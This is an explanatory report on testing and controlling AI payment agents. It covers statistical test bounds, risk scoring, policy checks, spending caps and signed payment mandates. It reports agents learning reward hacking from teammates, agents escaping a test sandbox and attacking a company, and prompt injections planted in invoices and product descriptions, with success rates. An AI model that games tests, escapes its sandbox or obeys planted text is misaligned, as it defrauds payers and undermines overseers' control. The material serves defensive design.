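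Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

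After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so rejection offered little protection. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When the record was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. If payment agents behave the same way, a firm that catches one gaming a check should remove the example from any log the others read.

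### Testing with simulated accounts

A company can test for all these failures before it gives an agent real authority. It builds a copy of the agent's working environment, with a simulated bank, invented suppliers, a mailbox and an accounting system. The agent uses the same tools as in live work, but the payment function only changes numbers in a database.

Staff should score the test from the simulated bank's records, not from the agent's own report. They compare each payment with a list of correct payees and amounts drawn up in advance. They also check for changes the task did not call for, such as edited supplier records, deleted emails or extra payments, and fail an agent that made them even if it paid correctly.

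A simulation used to test a payment agent must have no route to real systems. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly offline cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A payment test should therefore contain no working bank passwords, even ones the agent has no reason to look for.

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), helps firms through a testing environment called the Supercharged Sandbox and a programme called AI Live Testing. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on both for its examples of good and poor practice.

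An agent may treat the same invoice differently each time, so each test case needs repeated runs. If an agent misdirects a particular invoice 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 30 runs have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of revealing it.

The test cases should include every past failure and the unusual invoices that staff now handle by hand. If the developers of the Grok-linked wallet had rerun past failures as tests after each software change, they might have noticed that their safeguard was gone.

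Tests with hostile inputs need to cover several levels of attacker effort. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) starts with existing attacks and moves to harder ones only when those fail. In the last stage, a language model revises the attack over ten rounds, taking the defence into account. The paper recommends making such adaptive attacks a standard part of testing.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker ten rounds, with feedback from the defended agent after each. It also tests web pages that the attacker prepared against one agent and then used unchanged on another. A company should include this case in its own tests, because a criminal can practise on a similar agent without alerting the real target.

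Tools for testing payment agents are still immature. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that the types of payment attack it covers are familiar, but that defenders cannot yet measure the effects when automated agents carry them out at machine speed.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the example company runs 3,000 simulated payments and sees no errors. That doesn't prove an error rate of zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the runs are independent, the company can find the error rate p at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

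(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If an agent completes about 3,000 test runs without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would still make 100 wrong payments a year and lose $475,000, twice what it loses at the actual rate of 1 in 2,000. Even at the actual rate, the agent would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without an error. The company therefore needs to know how many runs it takes to support a claim about the error rate when the test finds a few errors.

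| Wrong payments in the test | Runs needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Runs needed to claim a rate below 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 |

Staff must set the number of runs before they start. If they keep going until the results look good, the 95% no longer holds. They must also restart the count after changing the model or its instructions, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

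This method can't practically measure the risk of rare disasters. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 payments, or about once a year for this company, staff would need 300,000 runs without a failure, equal to three years of payments.

The runs must also be independent. They are not if the company tests 100 invoices 30 times each, because an agent that reads an invoice correctly once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same invoice. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 194 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Repeating invoices helps find unstable behaviour, but a low claimed rate needs tests on a wide variety of invoices.

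### Why the bound fails against an adaptive attacker

Testing an agent on a random sample of last year's invoices gives a fair estimate of how often it will make mistakes when no one is trying to deceive it, but not of how likely an attacker is to succeed. If one wording in a million deceives the agent, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day.

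*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces most requests for human permission. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%, or about 4% if the ten repeats of each scenario add no information.

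The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that agent, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. His website led the agent through steps that each looked reasonable until it ran his program, without ever giving it a harmful order. Both results can be correct because the firm tested the agent on a fixed list of attacks, not on his.

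An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure.

A company can still use hostile tests to compare two defences by how many attempts each withstands, and to find weaknesses and fix them. But it cannot turn a clean result into a failure rate and multiply that by 400 payments a day, as it can with honest errors.

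Defences outside the model have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary software that checked the model's answers before users received them, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. A similar check on payments would still need supplier records that the agent cannot edit.

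## Ranking an agent's actions by how much harm they could do

A company can work out how much an attacker could take, even though testing can't show how often a determined attacker will succeed. The amount depends on the agent's tools, passwords and bank limits, which staff can look up before the agent makes its first payment. Staff can then rank the agent's actions by possible harm to decide which need strict controls and which the agent can take freely.

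### Listing the actions

The list should cover everything the agent can do, which is often more than the company has asked it to do. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that "capability is not authority". For example, an agent may be able to sign a transaction that its mandate does not allow. Gong recommends recording each agent's capabilities and authority, who operates it, what evidence links its actions to an instruction, and who can stop it.

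Staff at the example company would list what every function in each tool can do. One function may need several entries, because the same payment function can pay a supplier whose account number is on file or send money to a stranger, which is far more dangerous. Staff also need to check what each password permits, such as creating payees or raising limits on the bank's website.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) recommends that the list also include any agent whose statements a customer could reasonably rely on. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Although the chatbot had moved no money, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

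### The harm formula

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would fail to recover, and the amount owed at default. If a borrower owes $100,000, has a 2% chance of defaulting and would leave 40% unpaid, the expected loss is $800.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this method to agents:

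expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but their paper is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's views. They chose the paper's numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real agents.

The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps an agent takes before a person checks its work. If each step has a probability h of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At the example company, h is 1 in 2,000 and T is 400 payments a day, so the agent has about an 18% chance of making at least one wrong payment each day. Nagaraj and Lee write that the probability rises faster than the number of steps, but under their formula it rises more slowly. Doubling the payments to 800 raises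 it to 33%, slightly less than double.

Severity is the harm that remains after the firm has recovered what it can. The share it recovers is the chance of noticing the error in time multiplied by the chance of correcting it once noticed. The example company recovers 5% of misdirected money. It might notice one wrong payment in ten in time and get the money back in half of those cases.

Blast radius is how much money, and how many accounts or firms, one wrong action can reach. For an average payment at the example company, it is $5,000. To find the expected loss for a day, the company also multiplies by the number of payments:

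400 × 1/2,000 × $5,000 × 0.95 = $950 a day

One fault that misdirects a whole day's payments, such as a corrupted supplier list, costs $2 million × 0.95 = $1.9 million. That is 2,000 times the average daily loss, or eight years of ordinary losses.

### Why the average cannot set the controls

Suppose such a fault happens on one working day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years. It would add only $190 to the average daily loss, raising it from $950 to $1,140. A finance director who looked only at the average would see little reason to spend money preventing the fault, even if a single occurrence could bankrupt the company.

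Banks have the same problem with loans. They cover average losses through the interest they charge, but they also hold capital, a reserve of their owners' money, against much worse years. The international formula for this reserve is based on a loss so large that a worse one should occur only once in 1,000 years.

Some measures of bad days also miss rare disasters. Value at risk at 99% is the loss that a firm exceeds on no more than 1% of days. The example company's value at risk is $9,500, the cost of two wrong payments, and it stays the same if the whole-day fault occurs once in 1,000 days. But the fault raises expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of days, from about $10,000 to about $199,000. Nagaraj and Lee base their limits on expected shortfall because value at risk can hide an unacceptable loss.

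Multiplying separate averages also understates the harm, because the three factors tend to rise together. A successful attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the firm's checks and uses permissions that the agent doesn't normally use. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, with 3% under attack. Multiplying the average factors gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The simulation shows how the error arises, but the size of the error depends on the values they chose.

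The probability of a successful attack is also hard to estimate, whereas severity and blast radius depend mostly on the payment system and the agent's permissions. A ranking should therefore rely mainly on those two.

### Scoring six actions

Aldridge and Krawciw score systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and policy mutability (how often retraining or updates change a system's behaviour). The firm then calculates an average of the scores, using weights it chooses. Aldridge and Krawciw would require continuous monitoring and a kill switch for any system that averages 2.5 or above. The kill switch halts the agent and cancels any actions it has not yet completed.

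Their reversibility scale is inconsistent. They give a fraud-blocking agent a 1 because its harm is hard to reverse, but give a hedge fund 2 to 3 for a similar reason. A higher number in a risk score has to mean more risk, so here 3 means that the company usually cannot undo the action. With equal weights, this change raises the fraud-blocking agent's score from the published range of 2.0 to 2.5 to between 2.5 and 3.0.

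Aldridge and Krawciw designed the scales to compare whole systems. To rank the actions of a single agent, the example company needs narrower definitions:

| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person approves exceptions | People review only afterwards |
| Reversibility | The company can undo it alone | The company needs help that it will probably get | The company usually cannot undo it |
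| Blast radius | Moves no money | Up to one invoice | Up to the whole bank balance |
| Policy mutability | Behaviour is fixed | Behaviour changes with periodic updates | Behaviour changes continuously |

With equal weights, six of the agent's actions score as follows:

| Action | Autonomy | Reversibility | Blast radius | Mutability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a bank balance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
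| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Email a supplier about an invoice | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Schedule a payment for tomorrow to an account on file | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Pay an account on file now | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Pay a new payee now | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |

Paying an account on file scores 2 for reversibility because a regular supplier that is overpaid will probably return the excess or deduct it from the next invoice. A new payee has no such reason to cooperate. Paying a new payee also has a larger blast radius because the company has no order or payment history to compare the amount with. It is the only action that passes the 2.5 threshold.

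The autonomy and mutability scores are the same in every row because one agent, running on one model, takes all six actions. A company that scored only those two would give every action 2.5 and could not tell which to restrict. Aldridge and Krawciw make a similar point about Situational Awareness, a hedge fund whose human managers chose its trades. It would score low on autonomy and mutability, yet in July 2026 heavy borrowing and a concentrated bet on AI companies forced it to sell its publicly traded shares. Its assets fell from a reported $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks.

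An average can also hide one extreme score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses 12 scales, so an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s would average only 1.17. The framework therefore uses the highest single score in the final rating as well. The example company could adopt a simpler rule and apply its strictest controls to any action that scores 3 for reversibility, whatever its average.

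More detailed scales do not always help. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates impact from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for changing a trading or credit system without human confirmation. It also rates autonomy from 1 to 5, so it counts the missing confirmation twice. Its rule about who sets the impact score is more useful. The head of the business line sets it and the chief risk officer or a deputy must countersign, so the team that wants to use the agent cannot decide alone that it is safe.

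The autonomy score describes how a firm uses an agent, not how capable its model is. Han gives the example of a credit agent that needs much stronger controls if the lender lets it refuse loans than if it summarises applicants' files for a human reviewer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise assigns an autonomy tier to each deployment. A firm chooses the tier based on the agent's settings, then checks whether the agent behaves that way in practice. If the settings require approval for every payment but some payments go out without it, the firm should raise the score.

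Aldridge and Krawciw call their score a triage instrument, not a validated measure of risk. A company can use it to decide which actions to examine first, but not to calculate how many times more dangerous an action scoring 2.75 is than one scoring 2.25.

### The argument that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a firm cannot control irreversible harm by detecting it or by trying to reverse it. It has to make the harmful action impossible. Their model gives a firm three controls: it can review actions, improve its ability to reverse them, or remove them from the agent's reach. Enough review and reversal can reduce recoverable losses almost to zero, but in the model they have no effect on irreversible losses. However much the firm spends on them, its expected shortfall at 99% cannot fall below

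smallest irreversible loss × (probability of that loss ÷ 1%)

as long as the probability is no more than 1%.

Suppose the example company keeps $2 million in its account and the agent can send all of it to a new payee in one payment. If this happened once in 1,000 days and cost $1.9 million, the average loss over the worst 1% of days would be at least $1.9 million × (0.1% ÷ 1%) = $190,000. Directors who limit that average to $50,000 cannot meet the limit through review or reversal. They have to remove the agent's ability to make the payment, for example by setting a cap or by sending large payments through separate software with its own authorisation.

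The company can do this calculation before it builds any controls. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, irreversible losses of at least $50,000 had a probability of about 0.6%, which gave a minimum of nearly $30,000, against a limit of $2,500. The cheapest set of controls that met their limits blocked about 99% of the irreversible actions, even though Nagaraj and Lee had given prevention the highest cost per unit.

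They reach a similar result for monitoring while an agent runs. If irreversible actions occur at random, at an average rate of Λ a day that monitoring cannot change, the probability of at least one in T days is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the agent makes a payment that costs the example company its balance once every 1,000 days on average, the chance of this happening within 250 working days is 22%. Adding monitors, making alarms more sensitive or checking more often would not lower that chance, because a monitor detects the payment only after it is final. Removing half of the ways the agent could make such a payment would halve the rate and reduce the chance to 12%. Nagaraj and Lee found the same pattern in a simulation, but the simulation generated these losses independently of the monitors, so no other result was possible.

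Both results depend heavily on the assumption that nobody can intercept the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and write that a firm must justify the assumption for each system. The assumption is reasonable for one instant payment that goes straight from the agent to the bank, but not for the fault that misdirects a whole day's payments. A monitor cannot bring back the first of those 400 payments, but it can stop the rest. If the company halts the agent after an hour, it loses $237,500 instead of $1.9 million.

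### When a payment can wait for review

The result also weakens if the company holds a payment for review before sending it. If reviewers stop a share q of the catastrophic payments, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the minimum loss by 1 − q. When q is 90%, the example company's minimum falls from $190,000 to $19,000. Ordinary errors add about $10,000, bringing the total to about $29,000, below the directors' $50,000 limit. Review can therefore replace some prevention, provided that reviewers actually stop 90% of the catastrophic payments.

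Even good review can let through many losses if the agent acts often enough. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined but did not have time to examine everything. About 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in an irreversible loss. At a million sessions a year, that rate would mean about 660 losses.

The hold must also last longer than it takes to notice the problem and respond. If an alarm takes 10 minutes to sound and an employee takes another 20 to cancel the payment, the hold must last more than 30 minutes. Instant payment systems don't provide a hold, so the company has to hold the instruction itself before sending it to the bank.

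Nagaraj and Lee claim that only prevention works, but they count a compulsory delay or confirmation step as prevention because the firm builds it in before the agent acts. A company can therefore keep an irreversible action if it adds a delay that the agent cannot skip and uses the time to check, rather than relying on alarms that sound after the money has gone.

### How a ranking goes wrong

In the table of six actions, changing a supplier's bank details scores 1.75, the same as reading a balance. The change itself moves no money, and staff can reverse it in seconds. But if a payment to the "account on file" follows, as in the earlier invoice fraud, the two steps together amount to paying a new payee. They score 1.75 and 2.25 separately, so a company that applied strict controls only at 2.5 and above would miss them, even though the combination deserves 2.75.

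Aldridge and Krawciw describe the same problem in systems whose parts have each passed their own checks. In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank uses an outside supplier's language model to summarise suspected fraud, and sends it only a transaction number and a risk score. A later software change also sends the model the full transaction notes, one of which contains a customer's account number. Private data now leaves the bank even though every part still works as designed.

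Checking every sequence of actions is impractical. Six actions make 36 sequences of two steps and 216 of three, and a real agent has many more than six. Staff can instead work backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it, as banks do in reverse stress testing. For the example company, the failure is money reaching an account that no person has verified. The agent could cause this by paying a new payee, editing a supplier's record, or logging in to the bank's website and changing a saved payee there.

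Any action that can change where a payment goes should have the same reversibility and blast radius scores as the most harmful payment it makes possible. Under this rule, the score for changing a supplier's bank details rises from 1.75 to 2.75, the same as for paying a new payee.

A correct ranking can also go out of date without anyone changing the agent's instructions. Gong points out that a tool update can change what an agent does under the same mandate, and that a new model version can change the risk under the same spending limits. For example, if the software that connects the agent to the bank gains a function for issuing refunds, the agent could start issuing them before anyone has ranked that action.

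Permissions that the agent already has but rarely uses can be just as dangerous. Nagaraj and Lee compare them to the unused part of a credit line. A borrower who has drawn $20,000 of a $100,000 line may draw the other $80,000 when in trouble, so the bank cannot assume its exposure will stay at $20,000. If the agent usually pays $5,000 but its bank login allows $100,000 per payment, the company should use $100,000 to calculate the blast radius, because an attacker would try to take that much.

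The company can catch many of these changes with ordinary software that compares the agent's current tools and permissions with the ranked list every day. It should block anything missing from the list until someone has scored it. A new refund function might sit unused for a day as a result, but that costs far less than learning about the function after losing $100,000. With similar caution, Aldridge and Krawciw treat an agent's authority as unlimited if there is no documented limit on what it may do alone.

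## Setting limits the agent cannot change

Paying a new payee is the most dangerous action on the example company's list. Writing "never pay a new supplier more than $20,000" in the agent's instructions would not reliably restrict it, because a prompt injection in an invoice could lead the agent to ignore that rule.

Instructions can also fail when nobody is attacking the agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that language models lose track of a task over long contexts and react to small changes in wording. A rule may therefore have less effect after the agent has processed 300 invoices. Han found that a supplier's routine model update can also change a financial decision, so an agent that followed a rule before an update may break it afterwards.

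A policy check only compares numbers and records, so it doesn't have these weaknesses. A payment of $25,000 exceeds a cap of $20,000 whatever is written on the invoice. Mao and colleagues call this kind of check the most robust single defence of an agent's decisions, although it adds some delay and works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

Google took a similar position in its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases made by agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires all validation to happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

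### One payment request, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to pay a supplier $5,000. It sends the policy check a request containing the supplier's reference number, the amount, the invoice number and the purchase order number. It does not send a bank account number, so it cannot send a wrong one. The check then runs four tests:

1. **Payee.** The check looks up the supplier in a record that the agent can read but not edit, and takes the account number from there.
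2. **Amount.** It compares the $5,000 with the cap on a single payment and with the amount still unpaid on the purchase order.
3. **Purpose.** It confirms that the invoice is due and that the warehouse has recorded the delivery. It ignores any explanation the agent writes, because an agent that a criminal has deceived may write a convincing one.
4. **Running total.** It adds the $5,000 to the day's payments and compares the result with the daily cap.

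The spending-cap check must reserve each payment's amount before it releases the payment. Otherwise, if $10,000 remains under the cap and two copies of the agent each request $8,000 at the same moment, both requests could pass.

If a payment fails a test, the check blocks it or refers it to a person. If the check itself stops working, the company should send no payments until someone repairs it, because a late payment to a supplier usually costs less than a payment to a criminal.

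A separate signing service sends the approved payment to the bank. It holds the bank credential, which the agent cannot access, and accepts requests only from the policy check. Mao and colleagues recommend this separation because a deceived agent cannot reveal or misuse a credential it does not have. The service must send exactly the account number and amount that the check approved. Otherwise, a compromised tool could change them after approval, even if the agent reasoned correctly.

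The company also has to close other routes to the bank, such as a web browser with a saved banking password.

Finally, companies can usually ask their bank to enforce a daily maximum on an account or user, which still holds if an attacker takes over the company's own systems. However, the bank can't compare a payment with an invoice, and its other defences may not suit agents. The American Banker article *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders said at a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

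### What each limit stops

The company needs several limits because each one leaves a gap. It might choose these:

| Limit | Example setting | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The paying agent cannot edit supplier records | Actions the agent doesn't need to take | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
| Approved payees | A person must verify an account before it counts as known | Large payments to strangers | Wrong payments to real suppliers |
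| Per-payment cap | $25,000 | A single very large error | Many smaller errors |
| Cumulative cap | $2.5 million a day to known suppliers, $20,000 to new or changed payees | Losses that build up during a day | Smaller losses repeated every day |
| Velocity limit | 75 payments an hour | A sudden burst of payments | A slow theft |
| Expiry | Permission to pay today's invoices ends at 6 p.m. | Later use of an old permission | Misuse before 6 p.m. |

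Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. Mao and colleagues recommend tying each permission to a narrow task instead of giving the agent standing authority over an account. Each morning, the example company could issue a permission that covers only the invoices due that day.

A velocity limit gives people time to react. The agent normally makes 50 payments an hour but could send one every second. At that speed, 500 payments averaging $5,000 would use up the $2.5 million cap in just over eight minutes. A limit of 75 payments an hour would stretch that to nearly seven hours.

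If the $20,000 cap resets at midnight, a criminal could take $20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later. A cap on the total paid in the previous 24 hours, recalculated for every payment, prevents this.

### Separating the agent that creates a payee from the one that pays

In the earlier invoice fraud, one agent changed the supplier's bank details and then paid the new account. The company can prevent this by using two agents with different credentials. The first reads suppliers' letters and proposes changes to their records, but has no payment function. The second pays invoices and can read the records but not change them.

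Approvals from two agents may not be independent. Mao and colleagues warn that one attack might defeat several approvers if they all run on the same language model. If both of the company's agents read the same forged letter, both may accept it as genuine. A person should therefore confirm the new account by phone before the company treats it as known.

The policy check also needs its own connection to the supplier records. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found that when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent use the same MCP server, an attacker who controls the server can influence both sides of the sale. A policy check has the same problem if it reads supplier records through the agent's MCP server, because an attacker could alter both the request and the record.

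The company should also separate duties for changing the limits. Neither agent should be able to edit them, and an employee who asks for a higher cap should not approve it.

### Paying the same invoice twice

Suppose the bank accepts a $5,000 payment but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error message and tries again. The bank now has two valid instructions and pays the supplier twice.

The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, a unique label for each intended payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the software returns the result of the first request and doesn't pay again. The policy check should build the key from the supplier's reference and the invoice number, because if the agent made up a new key for each attempt, the second request would look like a new payment.

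The check must save the key before the signing service contacts the bank, so that a record of the possible payment survives a crash. If the bank's reply is lost, the check should query the bank for the payment's status and keep the $5,000 reserved until it gets an answer. The agent can try again only after the bank confirms that the first payment failed.

Many payment providers discard old keys, sometimes after a day, so the company should keep its own copies. The key also won't prevent a duplicate payment if a supplier resends invoice 1047 as 1047-A. The amount test usually will, because the purchase order has no unpaid balance left. If the company pays an invoice in instalments, each one needs its own key.

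### The worst day at the example company

The company pays about $2 million on an average day, so a daily cap of $2.5 million leaves room for busy days. With that cap alone, the company could lose up to $2.5 million a day to redirected payments if its supplier list were corrupted. It adds a cap of $20,000 a day on all payments to new or changed accounts combined. A redirected payment has to go to an account other than the supplier's verified one, so it counts towards the smaller cap. This limits the daily loss from redirected payments to $20,000, the value of four average payments.

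The smaller cap also helps the company meet the directors' $50,000 limit on the average loss over the worst 1% of days. If the once-in-1,000-days payment can cost no more than $19,000 after recoveries, the minimum for that average falls from $190,000 to $1,900.

These figures depend on who decides that an account is known. If the software automatically marked an account as known after one successful payment, a criminal could collect $5,000 on Monday and up to $2.5 million on Tuesday. The cap also resets each day, so a criminal who took $20,000 every working day would reach $2.5 million after 125 working days unless somebody noticed the theft.

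Neither daily cap stops the agent from sending the wrong amount to a real supplier. If the agent misreads $5,000 as $50,000, the per-payment cap blocks the payment. If it misreads $5,000 as $15,000, only the comparison with the purchase order can catch the error, and the comparison will miss it if the order covers $60,000 of goods over a year. The supplier will probably return the excess, so the company should lose less than it would to a criminal. It could lose more to a dishonest supplier it has already approved.

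### Signed mandates in agent payment schemes

The example company can rely on its own policy check, but an online shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent can't see the stranger's limits. Payment schemes introduced in 2025 and 2026 address this with digitally signed mandates. The signature lets the shop confirm whose key signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the customer is away. Suppose a customer wants a pair of shoes for no more than $200:

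1. The agent drafts an open mandate, which states the limits but not the final purchase. A trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model, shows it to the customer for approval.
2. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop signs a final basket with the price.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact basket with its own key. The open mandate names this key, so another agent cannot use it.
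4. The shop checks the basket against the customer's limits on goods. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the limits on spending before it releases the payment details.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's limits resemble those of the example company. A mandate can restrict the payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the number of payments and the dates. In AP2's sample, the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it buys shoes for $199. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

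Enforcing a total budget is harder because somebody has to add up every purchase made under the mandate. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The documentation allows credential providers and card networks to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to, so part of the protection depends on the agent's own software. Google suggests adding another policy check, in which ordinary code examines each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

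Several copies of an agent might also use one mandate at the same time. Aviv and colleagues rated the severity of reusing a mandate at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents working together. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a single-use number to each mandate, so a second attempt to use the mandate fails.

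The card industry is working on its own schemes. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces proof of what a customer authorised, which helps settle disputes but does not prevent a bad purchase. EMVCo, the standards body owned by the major card networks, is developing a framework that would give shops and banks access to similar information, according to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, October 2026).

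Other projects aim to make agents recognisable across networks. The Straits Times (2026), in *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, describes common standards for identifying agents, under which each company keeps its own risk controls. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two dozen firms, including Visa and Mastercard, have joined the payments company Rain to standardise how customers authorise agents.

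Other agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The Machine Payments Protocol, written by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, can tie a payment to one exact request, so nobody can use it to buy something else. It also lets an agent set money aside in advance and spend it in small amounts, but no more than the sum set aside. Mao and colleagues note that a program on a blockchain can enforce spending limits that are hard to tamper with, but changing those limits takes time and costs a fee.

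Mao and colleagues considered the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature of the schemes they reviewed in early 2026. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own.

### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature doesn't prove that a mandate matches what the customer wanted, as the attack in *Whispers of Wealth* showed. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks on their test system for all eight AP2 threats they rated high risk. In one of these threats, which they scored 7.2 out of 10, an attacker feeds the agent false information before anyone signs.

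Louck and colleagues measured three attacks of this kind, using the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run by default. In each, a dishonest shop planted text in a product description:

| What the planted text did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to fetch another customer's payment details | 90% |
| Told the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 56% |
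| Falsely claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued and a dearer one had replaced it | 73.3% |

The false claim contains no instruction for a filter or a cautious model to reject. It succeeded against all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but only 1.2% of the time against a model from another company. The 73.3% success rate is for the newer of two small Gemini models. The rate for the older one was 23.3%, so a routine upgrade would have made the agent easier to deceive.

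A mandate could not have stopped the agent from fetching another customer's details, because the agent does this before any mandate for the purchase exists. Louck and colleagues prevented it by not letting the agent choose the account, much as the example company's policy check looks up the supplier's account number itself. To catch altered baskets, they compared each signed basket with a saved copy of what the shop had displayed. Together, these measures blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases.

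The false claim creates no inconsistency to detect, because the basket matches the listing. Louck and colleagues could do no better than ask the customer to confirm when the agent chose the more expensive of two suitable products. They skip this question if the customer has set a budget. A customer who allows $200 for shoes therefore has no protection from a shop that steers the agent from a $120 pair to a $199 pair.

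### The US market access rule

Stockbrokers have had to apply limits outside their trading programs for more than a decade. Some US brokers used to let clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. Most of the rule's requirements have an equivalent for an agent that makes payments:

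| What the rule requires of a broker | Equivalent for a payment agent |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit | Daily caps |
| Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size | Per-payment cap and comparison with the purchase order |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Idempotency key |
| Give access only to authorised people and accounts | Least privilege and separate credentials |
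| Keep the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" | Limits that neither the agent nor its supplier can change |
| Review the controls every year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Regular review by someone senior |

The credit and capital limits count orders when the broker sends them, not when the exchange completes them. Suppose a client has a limit of $1 million and its agent sends buy orders of $50,000 each. The broker must block the 21st order even if none of the first 20 has found a seller. The example company applies the same principle by reserving money before it pays.

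The requirement for exclusive control matters most for agents. A broker cannot let the client's trading agent, or the company that built the agent, control the credit limit. Similarly, a firm that rents a payment agent should not let the supplier run the policy check.

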